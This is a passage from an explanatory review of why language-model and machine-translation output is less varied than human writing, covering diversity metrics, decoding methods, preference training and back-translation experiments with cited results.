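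GPT-4o also used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its continuations. An uncommon word can make a single text look richer, but using it in about a quarter of the texts makes the collection more uniform.

More recent comparisons also find complex sentences. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of scientific papers had a Flesch–Kincaid grade level of 13.1, compared with 25.4 for reviews by Llama-3.3-70B and 13.7 for those by Claude Haiku 4.5. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves.

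Older models show the reverse pattern. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* compares human-written news articles with text from early base versions of Llama, Mistral and Falcon. People wrote longer sentences and used more nouns and adjectives, while the models used more pronouns. This reversal fits the difference that Reinhart and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models.

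### Vocabulary measures that disagree

Recent models often use a more varied vocabulary than people, as measured by MTLD. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compared human texts with emails, essays, social media posts and workplace messages written by 18 recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model's texts had a higher MTLD than the human texts in all four genres.

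However, the human texts were old emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages, not answers to the same prompts. The tweets and chat messages averaged only about 14 words, which is too short for a reliable MTLD. The emails are a fairer comparison because they averaged about 120 words, and the models scored higher there too. Similarly, in one group of creative texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the average MTLD was 190.8 for models and 97.2 for people.

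The type-token ratio often gives the opposite result. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the human reviews had a ratio of 0.73 and the models' reviews had ratios from 0.57 to 0.70. The human reviews averaged 155 words and the models' averaged 194 to 516, so length explains some of the gap. But length can't easily explain why Llama-3.3-70B, the model with the shortest reviews, had the lowest ratio.

The same conflict appears in Hindi. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) finds that most models use a larger number of distinct words than human authors, but their text has a lower type-token ratio, as one would expect if the models simply wrote more text.

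In an extreme case, a difference in text length reverses the ranking of two models by vocabulary diversity. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares text in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Gemini's type-token ratios were between 0.81 and 0.96, and GPT-4o Mini's were between 0.46 and 0.71. But GPT-4o Mini produced 3.5 times as many different words, because Gemini's outputs were very short.

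The words that models overuse also change from one generation to the next. In every genre, the median model in *SlopBench* used "tapestry" and "delve" at or below the human rate. The em dash was a more durable sign of model-generated text. The lowest rate for any model in any genre was twelve times the highest human rate. Some of that gap may reflect the age of the human texts and the typing habits of the time.

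*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that human writers use a larger vocabulary of words and phrases than language models and vary their phrasing more. MTLD could miss the models' repeated phrases because it counts single words within a text, not phrases that recur across texts.

### Repeated sentence structures

Sentence structure shows a gap between model-generated and human text more consistently than vocabulary does. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) labeled each word's part of speech and looked for label sequences that recurred across a set of texts. They call the most frequent sequences syntactic templates. For instance, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template.

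One study compared nine models' summaries of film reviews, news articles and medical evidence with summaries written by people. The table counts templates of six words.

| Task | Human summaries with a template | Models' summaries with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46.4% | 89.2% to 99.6% | 0.040 | 0.041 to 0.151 |
| News | 36.0% | 83.2% to 97.4% | 0.013 | 0.024 to 0.042 |
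| Medical evidence | 83.3% | 67.0% to 99.7% | 0.049 | 0.011 to 0.052 |

Counting templates per word is fairer, because a long summary is more likely than a short one to contain at least one template. The gap for film reviews is much smaller on this measure. GPT-4o and OLMo-7B had almost the same rate as people (0.041 against 0.040), though Llama-3-70B had nearly four times the human rate. For medical evidence, seven of the nine models used fewer templates per word than people did, because medical reviews are formulaic whoever writes them.

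In news, every model used at least 1.8 times as many templates per word as the human-written summaries. Those summaries are an unusually demanding standard, however, since the full articles, also written by people, had 0.020 templates per word, not far below the models' 0.024 to 0.042.

More random sampling didn't remove the templates. When Shaib and colleagues varied OLMo-7B's sampling settings, between 95.8% and 97.8% of its film summaries still contained one. The model was reusing structures from its training data. The researchers found 75% of its templates among the most common part-of-speech sequences there, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences.

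Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, used a detailed hand-built grammar of English to analyze sentence structure. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write each opening paragraph. The journalists used a wider range of sentence constructions than any model did.

The researchers also compared base models from 2023 with newer instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The newer models wrote longer sentences, averaging about 22 to 29 tokens compared with 18 to 20 for the base models, but used a narrower range of constructions. Their sentences were also easier for the grammar program to parse.

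Results for words differed, with the 2023 models showing the highest lexical diversity, the journalists less, and the newer models the least. Gude and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the variety of grammatical types of word, such as verbs that take a particular kind of object, not the number of different words. The two generations of models also received different kinds of prompt, so instruction tuning may not be the only reason they differ. Newer models tended to leave out names, dates and measurements, which also removes some constructions.

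### Similar answers from different models

Text can be varied within each answer but still repetitive if every answer makes the same point. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended prompts based on real chatbot conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 25 models and measured the similarity (at most 1) between the answers' embeddings.

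For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline for these numbers because any two answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. The share above 0.8 in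 the original study was about two to three times as high. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues gave models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around rivers and the other around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The answers were heavily concentrated on one idea, so the description of two clusters was wrong. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer models were no more varied than the earlier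 ones on this measure.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might also be concentrated. Neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd workers but discarded the set because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. Answers from different models were much more similar than answers from different people, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses. Because it compares models with people, this study is better evidence of a gap than the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*, although creativity tests cover only a small part of what people ask models to write.

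When asked which sentences in a text matter, models agree with each other several times more than with human readers, according to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026).

### What changes the size of the gap

The strongest evidence that models write less varied text than people is that their answers to the same prompt are more alike and that they use a narrower range of sentence constructions. The evidence for less varied vocabulary is weaker, and the result can reverse depending on the measure, the genre or the length of the text. Little evidence suggests that recent instruction-tuned models write simple sentences, and several studies find the opposite.

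The prompt also affects how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors again, this time telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how widely the answers spread rose from 13.8 to 44.8. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so much of the gain may have been in wording. The study did not test whether the metaphors were good.

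Sampling settings can have a similar effect on short answers. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the entropy of people's and models' word choices, which is higher when the choices are spread more evenly. People had the highest entropy when completing sentences, but in a word-association task they ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable.

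A model can also reduce variety by editing text that people wrote. In a study of more than 880,000 texts, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Measures of meaning alone would miss this loss of variety. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers from before ChatGPT, and 87% of the similarity scores between the originals and the polished versions were above 0.95.

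Developers can also select for variety when they generate training data. Greenstein and colleagues had a model propose several versions of each request for a software function, then kept the ones that added most to the collection's variety. A filter removed unrealistic requests. The resulting 1,793 examples were much more diverse than a hand-curated benchmark.

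## Why models write with less variety than their training data

The translation systems Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested may have lost rare words because they learned them badly, or because they learned them but left them out of their translations. Other experiments can separate these explanations. For language models, another possible cause is the further training developers use to make them give answers people prefer. Some of the gap also comes from the task, since a translation has to follow its source whether a person or a machine writes it.

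### Decoding

Suppose a source word has three acceptable translations, which human translators use 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The entropy of their choices is 1.30 bits. Suppose also that a model has learned these probabilities exactly. The variety of its output then depends on decoding, the procedure that picks words using the model's probabilities.

| Decoding method | First option | Second option | Third option | Entropy (bits) |
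|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sampling | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% | 1.10 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.85 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always the most probable | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Unrestricted sampling draws each option with the probability the model gives it. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, an option with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

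qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

so a temperature below 1 makes common options even more common. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top options whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. Here the first two add up to 0.9, which is above 0.85, so the third can never appear.

If a model always chooses the most probable translation of a word, the choice has 0 bits of entropy. The word always gets the same translation, even if the model gives a synonym 30% of the probability. The text as a whole still varies because the source sentences vary.

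Translation systems usually decode with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones. This favors probable wording across whole sentences.

Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, ran an experiment much like the example above. They replaced every occurrence of ten words in the training data with one of two substitutes for that word, split at a fixed rate, and trained a model on the altered text. When they sampled from the model, the two substitutes appeared at close to the original rate. With beam search, the more common substitute appeared more often than in the training data.

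The same thing happened with ordinary words. On 300,000 sentences from the English–French training data, sampled translations used words about as often as human translations did, except for extremely rare words. Beam search overused frequent words and underused rarer ones. The model had therefore learned roughly how often to use most of the rarer words, but beam search made them too infrequent in the output.

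Developers accept this loss because beam search gives good translations. In the same study, professional translators preferred the system's French 46.4% of the time and the human reference 42.0% of the time. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that switching from sampling to search raised a German–English system's BLEU score of 16.2 by 14 points. Some of that gain comes from BLEU's bias against varied wording rather than better accuracy.

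Roberts and colleagues also compared pronouns in the output of two translation systems. One was fully trained and used sampling. The other used beam search, and they stopped its training early so that both had the same BLEU score. Sampling recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the reference translations, and beam search recovered 4%. The beam search system had been trained on only a third of its data, in a single pass, which may explain part of the gap. But fully trained systems using beam search were also biased toward the more common pronouns, which were male pronouns in English and "sie" (which can mean "she", "they" or "you") in German.

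### Why unrestricted sampling also produces errors

If a model gave every possible sentence its true probability, sampling from it without restriction would be the same as drawing more sentences from the human distribution. Any measure of variety would then have the same average for both, provided that the samples were the same size. A small sample might still miss a rare option. Ten draws miss the 10% translation about 35% of the time, but so would ten human translations. (Such chance losses matter more when a new model trains on the sample, which a later section covers.)

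Ordinary training pushes a model toward these true probabilities, because predictions that are too narrow increase its average loss. In the example, a model that predicts 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of 1.30 bits, while one that predicts 80%, 15% and 5% has a loss of 1.45 bits.

Real models only approximate the true probabilities. Ott and colleagues tested their model's calibration, meaning whether its probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated model gives a group of translations a total probability of 20%, the human translation should be in that group 20% of the time. The English–French model was well calibrated for groups of 200 beam-search outputs, but to match the human distribution it would have to be calibrated for every possible group of sentences.

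Other tests showed that the model spread its probability too widely. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an average BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, while two samples from the model scored 28.6. For German the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. Sampled translations were more varied than human ones, and part of the extra variety was error. A set of 200 sampled French translations averaged 39.1 when scored against the closest of ten human references. A set of 200 beam-search outputs averaged 56.4, even though beam search that wide sometimes just copies the English source.

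Roberts and colleagues suggest that this spread comes from label smoothing, a technique that trains a model to keep some probability on words other than the correct one. In their experiments, label smoothing made sampled translations worse but hardly affected those produced by beam search, so developers who only use beam search might not notice the damage. Ott and colleagues did not report whether they used label smoothing.

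There is also evidence of the problem outside translation. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, made an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output, and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 unseen sentences:

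error(x) = log P(x) under the new model − log P(x) in the artificial language

The average error was negative, meaning that the new models underestimated the sentences' log probabilities. This is mathematically certain for any imperfect model, when averaged over sentences from the language it models. The error was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. Length may explain part of this, since longer sentences are less probable and have more words over which errors can add up.

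LeBrun and colleagues then looked for where the missing probability had gone. They found that the model gave too much probability to test sentences they had scrambled by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens, but not to common sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation of real sentences, but the improvement leveled off before the underestimation disappeared.

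The models tested were versions of GPT-2 and an older type of network, all tiny by current standards, so current models may make much smaller errors. But LeBrun and colleagues note that their artificial language probably has less structure than a natural one. They expect this to make it easier to learn, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

Small errors add up over a sentence. If a model puts 1% of its probability on unsuitable words at each step, a sampled sentence of 25 words has a 22% chance of containing at least one. Nucleus sampling removes many of these words because each has a low probability. It also removes acceptable but unlikely words, such as the third translation in the example, because a low probability doesn't show whether a word is wrong or merely unusual.

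Restricting the choice can still make some features of the text more like human writing. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained models on English Wikipedia and generated a million texts from each in three ways, including a random version of beam search. The table gives the distance between a Transformer's texts and human texts, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum).

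| Property | Unrestricted sampling | Nucleus sampling | Beam sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency by rank | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Text length | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.481 |
| Share of common function words | 0.023 | 0.062 | 0.323 |
| Share of numbers and punctuation | 0.081 | 0.065 | 0.205 |

Unrestricted sampling reproduced word frequencies almost exactly. The models were worse at matching the number of different words in a text of a given length, and the mismatch grew with length. Nucleus sampling from a Transformer came closest to human text on this measure. So a model can use each word at about the right rate across a million texts and still distribute the words wrongly within each text, for example by repeating itself.

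### Training on preferred answers

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers and then train it to produce answers that people or other models prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used this reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

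R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, P₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning, and P is the current probability. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from where it started, and β sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities that maximize the average reward are proportional to

P₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the three translations are instead three whole answers. If the most common one scores 0.1 higher than the others, and β is 0.05 as in the study, its odds against each of them rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 60% to 92%, and the entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.48 bits. Consistently rewarding a slight preference can therefore remove most of the variety, even if all three answers are good.

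People may well prefer common answers in this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators favor responses to which base models assign higher probability, even among equally correct ones. If the reward includes a typicality bonus of α log P₀, the formula above gives probabilities proportional to P₀^(1+α/β). This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of β/(α+β), but it is built into the model. If α is 43% of β, for example, the equivalent temperature is 0.7.

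Kirk and colleagues tested the effect on models with 7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both wording and meaning, after RLHF than after fine-tuning on examples alone. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. The two training methods did not differ meaningfully on a measure of whether summaries contradicted one another.

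According to the formula, a larger β should preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues found that raising β reduced the variety of summaries for a given post. Real training evidently doesn't reach the theoretical optimum, so the formula shows why preferences can narrow a model's output but doesn't predict how much. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful differences in variety for models that followed general instructions, perhaps because their measures work poorly on long answers.

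More recent evidence shows that fine-tuning on examples can reduce variety more than training on preferences does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. Across 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the results as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

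| Version | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity before preference training. Its fine-tuning examples were about 2.3 million synthetic answers from only two models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a broader range of sources, which restored part of the lost diversity. Preference training then removed much of it again. Some of the preferences came from GPT models, so the results don't reflect human taste alone.

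This points to narrow training data as a major cause, although the two versions differ in other ways. RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model much. Its rewards came largely from checks such as whether an answer was correct. RL-Zero models also learned less, solving 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

The models lost variety in meaning, but their variety of words stayed the same or rose. For stories, the Think model's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Part of that rise is probably because base models often repeat themselves. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) cites other studies in which preference training also reduced lexical and syntactic diversity, so the pattern in Olmo 3 may not hold for other models.

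Some loss of variety is desirable because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers, which can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop remained when they compared only correct answers. They found that 83% remained for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and under 10% for one set of programming problems. Stories have no correct answer. The trained models' stories were more alike, but a judge model chose them over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

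*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The paper also describes a study by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it, the reverse of what happened to the Think model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

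### The limits that the task sets

A translator can choose the words but not the subject, the facts or, mostly, the order of ideas. This is why independent human translations of the same text into French overlap as much as they do. Summarizing or rephrasing a document limits the writer in similar ways.

The semantic diversity of Olmo 3's outputs varied widely by task even before post-training. With the same sampling settings, the base model scored 0.54 on stories, 0.28 on one set of news summaries and 0.17 on grade-school math problems. It scored 0.45 on a second set of news summaries, so having a source text doesn't always make outputs similar. But the judge model rated the base model worse on that set, and bad summaries may have raised the diversity score.

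Following a source can also preserve variety. When a model rephrases a thousand articles, its output still covers their subjects, while a thousand answers to one prompt may all use the same idea. Rephrasing mainly reduces variety in style, as happened when language models polished people's writing without changing its meaning.

The comparisons by Kruger and Toral showed that human translators also simplify, so a translation model that matched its training data perfectly would reproduce this simplification.

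### What settings can change

Decoding is the only one of these causes that a user can remove completely, by sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation. The cost is that the model's errors then appear in the text. Lower temperatures and nucleus sampling hide many of those errors but don't correct the probabilities behind them, which takes better training. (The trade-off has a different result when the sampled text is the source side of back-translation, as the next section explains.)

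Changing the sampling settings does much less to reverse the effects of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests prompts on which a model should choose evenly among several options. The models gave the same option in over 94% of calls. For some prompts, the favored option led the next by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. Much higher temperatures would even out the choice, but they would also make unsuitable words likely, and the services that run these models don't allow them.

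Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model lost 11% of its semantic diversity when they switched from the recommended sampling settings to those used in their study, while the Think model lost 62% in fine-tuning. The recommended settings had a higher temperature but also stricter nucleus sampling, so the 11% figure somewhat understates the effect of temperature. Making the Think model answer without reasoning first didn't restore its diversity on most tasks, and it made its answers less accurate.

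Prompts can recover some variety. One method is to ask the model to list possible answers with a probability for each, and a program could then draw from the list at random. This uses the model's ability to describe a wider range of answers than it produces when asked for one at a time.

Changing the training is a more direct remedy. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring less familiar choices. In tests on summarizing and following instructions, this increased the variety of words and meanings, with quality comparable to ordinary RLHF. For translation and rephrasing, developers can also start from more varied source texts, since no setting can add subjects that the sources don't cover.

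## Training translation systems on back-translated sentences

Sampling makes a translation system's output more varied but less accurate. In back-translation, the added variety can outweigh the lost accuracy, because the synthetic sentences are only the new system's input. To test this, researchers generate the input in different ways, keep the human target sentences the same, and compare the resulting systems.

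### Five ways to generate the source sentences

Edunov, Ott and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*. They had 5.2 million English–German sentence pairs and added 24 million German news sentences with synthetic English sources. A German-to-English system wrote these sources with beam search, with unrestricted sampling and in three other ways:

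- Greedy search always took the single most probable next word.
- Restricted sampling drew each word at random from the ten most probable ones.
- Noised beam search started from the beam-search output and damaged it. A program deleted 10% of the words at random, replaced another 10% with a blank, and shuffled the rest so that no word moved more than three places.

| Synthetic sources | Average BLEU on five test sets | Perplexity of the sources |
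|---|---|---|
| None | 31.00 | – |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 31.96 | – |
| Restricted sampling | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Noised beam search | 33.43 | 2,824 |

Adding the beam-search pairs raised the score by 0.8 points. Switching from beam search to unrestricted sampling raised it by another 1.7, although the German sentences were the same. (Many of the test sentences were themselves translations, which affects such scores, as the next section explains.)

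The method also worked at a larger scale. Edunov and colleagues used sampling to generate source sentences for all 226 million of their German sentences, and their system reached 35.0 BLEU on the 2014 test set, compared with 33.3 for the commercial system DeepL. A group of six such systems came first in the human evaluation of a 2018 translation competition.

### The least natural sources worked best

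Beam search produced the least useful source sentences of the four types measured, even though their perplexity, at 72, was the closest to the 75 of human source sentences. The sampled sources had more than six times the human perplexity, and the noised ones had 37 times. These perplexities don't fit the explanation that beam-search sources are poor because they are less rich than human text, which would imply that the sources most like human text should be the best.

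Edunov and colleagues back-translated the German sides of 450,000 human pairs they had set aside, then scored the results with a simple language model trained on other English sentences from the same corpus, so differences in subject matter don't explain these figures. But mistakes also raise perplexity, and much of the increase came from them. One sampled source began with "Mr President", which was not in the German sentence, and the noised version of the same sentence contained "are of not BLANK based".

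Edunov and colleagues think these sources help by making training harder. During training, they measured how well the system could predict the German targets from each type of source. With beam-search sources, the perplexity of the German fell below 2 after five passes through the data, so the system had little left to learn from those pairs. With sampled sources, the German was harder to predict than with human sources. The researchers suggest that practice on varied and disordered input prepares a system for the different wordings and word orders of real text.

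Another result fits this explanation. Systems trained on beam-search or greedy sources improved a lot when the human pairs appeared more often in training. Those trained on sampled or noised sources didn't need the extra exposure.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Pairing each German sentence with an unrelated English one would make the targets even harder to predict, and the system would learn nothing about translation from it. The difficulty of a useful source has to come from features such as rare but correct words rather than from wrong words, and training loss can't be used to tell the two apart.

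Sampled sources were still worse than human ones. Edunov and colleagues started with 640,000 human sentence pairs and added German sentences with either human or sampled sources. The sampled sources gave 83% of the gain from human sources on news and 67% on a mixture of texts. Both shares are larger than those Burlot and Yvon found, although the two studies used different data and systems.

### When the reverse system is weak

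Edunov and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer human-translated sentence pairs, which made the reverse system worse. It scored 28.3 BLEU when trained on all 5.2 million pairs, 24.3 with 640,000 and 13.5 with 80,000. Sampling produced better final systems than beam search with 5.2 million and 640,000 pairs, but worse ones with 80,000.

This is probably because a weak system gives too much probability to wrong words. Sampling from a good system often replaces one acceptable word with another, but a weak system's translations already have many errors, and sampling mostly adds more.

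Above a certain level, however, the accuracy of the back-translated source sentences seems to matter less. In the original experiments, Sennrich and colleagues back-translated the same German sentences with systems whose quality differed by 6 BLEU points, but the English-to-German systems trained with the output differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

### A tag in place of noise

In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) proposed a different explanation for why noise helps. A system trained on back-translated pairs learns to write fluent German, but it also learns to translate too literally, because the machine-written sources follow the German closely. Noise makes these sources easy to recognize, so the system can learn the literal style for them alone and translate human sentences differently.

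If this is right, a simple label should work as well as noise. Caswell and colleagues put a special token, or tag, in front of each synthetic source sentence and left the sentence unchanged. They trained English-to-German systems on about 5 million human-translated pairs and 24 million pairs back-translated with beam search.

| Training data | Average BLEU, 2013–2018 test sets |
|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 32.05 |
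| With plain back-translations | 33.12 |
| With shuffled words | 34.57 |
| With full noise | 34.70 |
| With a tag | 34.83 |
| With a tag and full noise | 34.52 |

The tag gave the whole benefit of noise without changing a word of the source, and noise added nothing to it.

Caswell and colleagues then removed the human pairs and trained on back-translations alone. With no human sources to distinguish from the synthetic ones, noise should help only by improving the synthetic sources themselves, but it lowered the score from 31.20 to 30.28. In another test, they added noise to the human sources too, so that noise no longer identified the synthetic ones. The system scored 32.07, and tagging the synthetic sources raised the score to 33.53.

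They also added the tag to the start of ordinary test sentences to see what the system had learned to do with it. The average score fell by 2.9 points, and the share of output words that also occurred in the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%. That share was 5.9% in the human training pairs and 11.4% in the back-translated ones. The system had evidently learned to translate more literally, and to copy more, when the tag was present.

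Synthetic pairs can make a translation system worse if they are not tagged. In an English–French experiment with 41 million human pairs, adding 39 million untagged back-translations lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while adding the same back-translations with a tag raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each French experiment only once, without tuning the systems, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

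*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's translation system for some 200 languages, provides further evidence that tagging helps. Its back-translations came from both neural and statistical systems, and the final system translated better when each type had its own tag. The statistical back-translations were usually worse but still improved the final system. The researchers suggest that the two types have different, complementary errors.

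The tagging experiments for English–Romanian had only 600,000 human-translated sentence pairs. Adding noise to the back-translated sentences lowered the score from 32.6 to 32.0, while tagging them raised it to 33.0. Noise must therefore do more than mark sentences as back-translated. It also destroys information, which probably does more harm when human data is scarce.

Caswell and colleagues did not test sampling. Sampled sources may also be easy to recognize from their odd words, but unlike shuffled ones, they contain different translations of the same expression. The gain from restricted sampling is especially hard to explain by the model recognizing synthetic sources. Restricted sampling produced text with almost the same perplexity as human text, but training on it gave 1.2 BLEU points more than training on beam search output in the experiments by Edunov and colleagues.

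### Sampling without any human pairs

An experiment in *On Synthetic Data for Back Translation* (2022) happens to separate these explanations. Xu, Ruan and colleagues trained German-to-English systems on 4.5 million synthetic pairs, with and without human pairs.

| Synthetic sources | BLEU without human pairs | BLEU with human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.1 |
| Beam search | 27.6 | 32.7 |
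| Sampling | 29.2 | 34.1 |
| Half beam search, half sampling | 31.3 | 34.2 |

Sampling's advantage was 1.6 points without human pairs and 1.4 with them. If sampling only helped the system recognize synthetic sources, the advantage should have disappeared without human pairs, because every source was then synthetic. Sampling must therefore have had some benefit that a tag can't provide, at least for this language pair. In the equivalent test by Caswell and colleagues, artificial noise did harm.

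The mixture beat pure sampling by 2.1 points when there were no human pairs, but the difference almost vanished when they were added. One explanation is that a system needs some clean, accurate sources to learn from, and human pairs can provide these as well as beam search can.

### Quality and importance

Xu and colleagues explain the results with two properties of a source sentence. One is its quality as a translation of the target. The other, which they call importance, comes from an argument about probability. Let y be a human target sentence and x a possible source. A system that learns well from target text should give y a high probability, averaged over everything a person might have written as the source. Xu and colleagues derive a lower limit for the logarithm of this probability:

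log P(y) ≥ Σ P(x) log P(y | x)

The sum is over all source sentences, which nobody can list, so they estimate it from sentences that the reverse system produces. Those sentences have probability P(x | y) instead of P(x), and each one needs a weight to correct for the difference:

importance(x) = P(x) / P(x | y)

A source sentence has high importance if it is fairly common but the reverse system would seldom generate it for the given target. Beam search picks sources with a high P(x | y), which lowers their importance.

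To test the idea, Xu and colleagues produced back-translations with beam search, with sampling, and with beam search on a reverse system trained for only one pass through the data. They then trained a final system on each set, together with human-translated sentence pairs.

| Synthetic sources | BLEU of the sources | Log importance | BLEU of the final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.2 | −95.1 | 32.7 |
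| Beam search, undertrained reverse system | 18.5 | −95.1 | 31.6 |
| Sampling | 7.7 | −41.9 | 34.1 |

The two sets of beam-search sources had the same importance, and the more accurate set gave the better system. The undertrained reverse system's sources were so poor that adding them lowered the score below the 32.1 reached with human pairs alone. Sampling produced by far the least accurate sources, but they had the highest importance and gave the best result.

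These figures support the idea that accuracy isn't the only factor that matters, but they don't show that importance is the other one. The sampled sources were less natural than the beam-search ones. The paper estimates their average log P(x) at about −199, compared with −111 for beam search. Their importance was high only because the reverse system gave them extremely low probabilities, and it gives low probabilities to bad translations as well as unusual ones.

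The mathematical argument is also weaker than it looks, because the sum covers every source sentence, including those unrelated to y. Over a whole corpus, a system would get the highest total by ignoring the source and predicting each target sentence from its general frequency alone. Sennrich and colleagues saw the same failure when they used too many placeholder sources.

The pattern does not hold for every language pair either. For English to German, sampling was only slightly better than beam search (30.0 against 29.7). For Russian to English, it was slightly worse (35.6 against 35.9), although the sampled sources again had much higher importance.

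A method based on the two properties did work, however. For each target sentence, Xu and colleagues sampled 50 candidate sources and scored them with

γ × log importance + (1 − γ) × log P(x | y)

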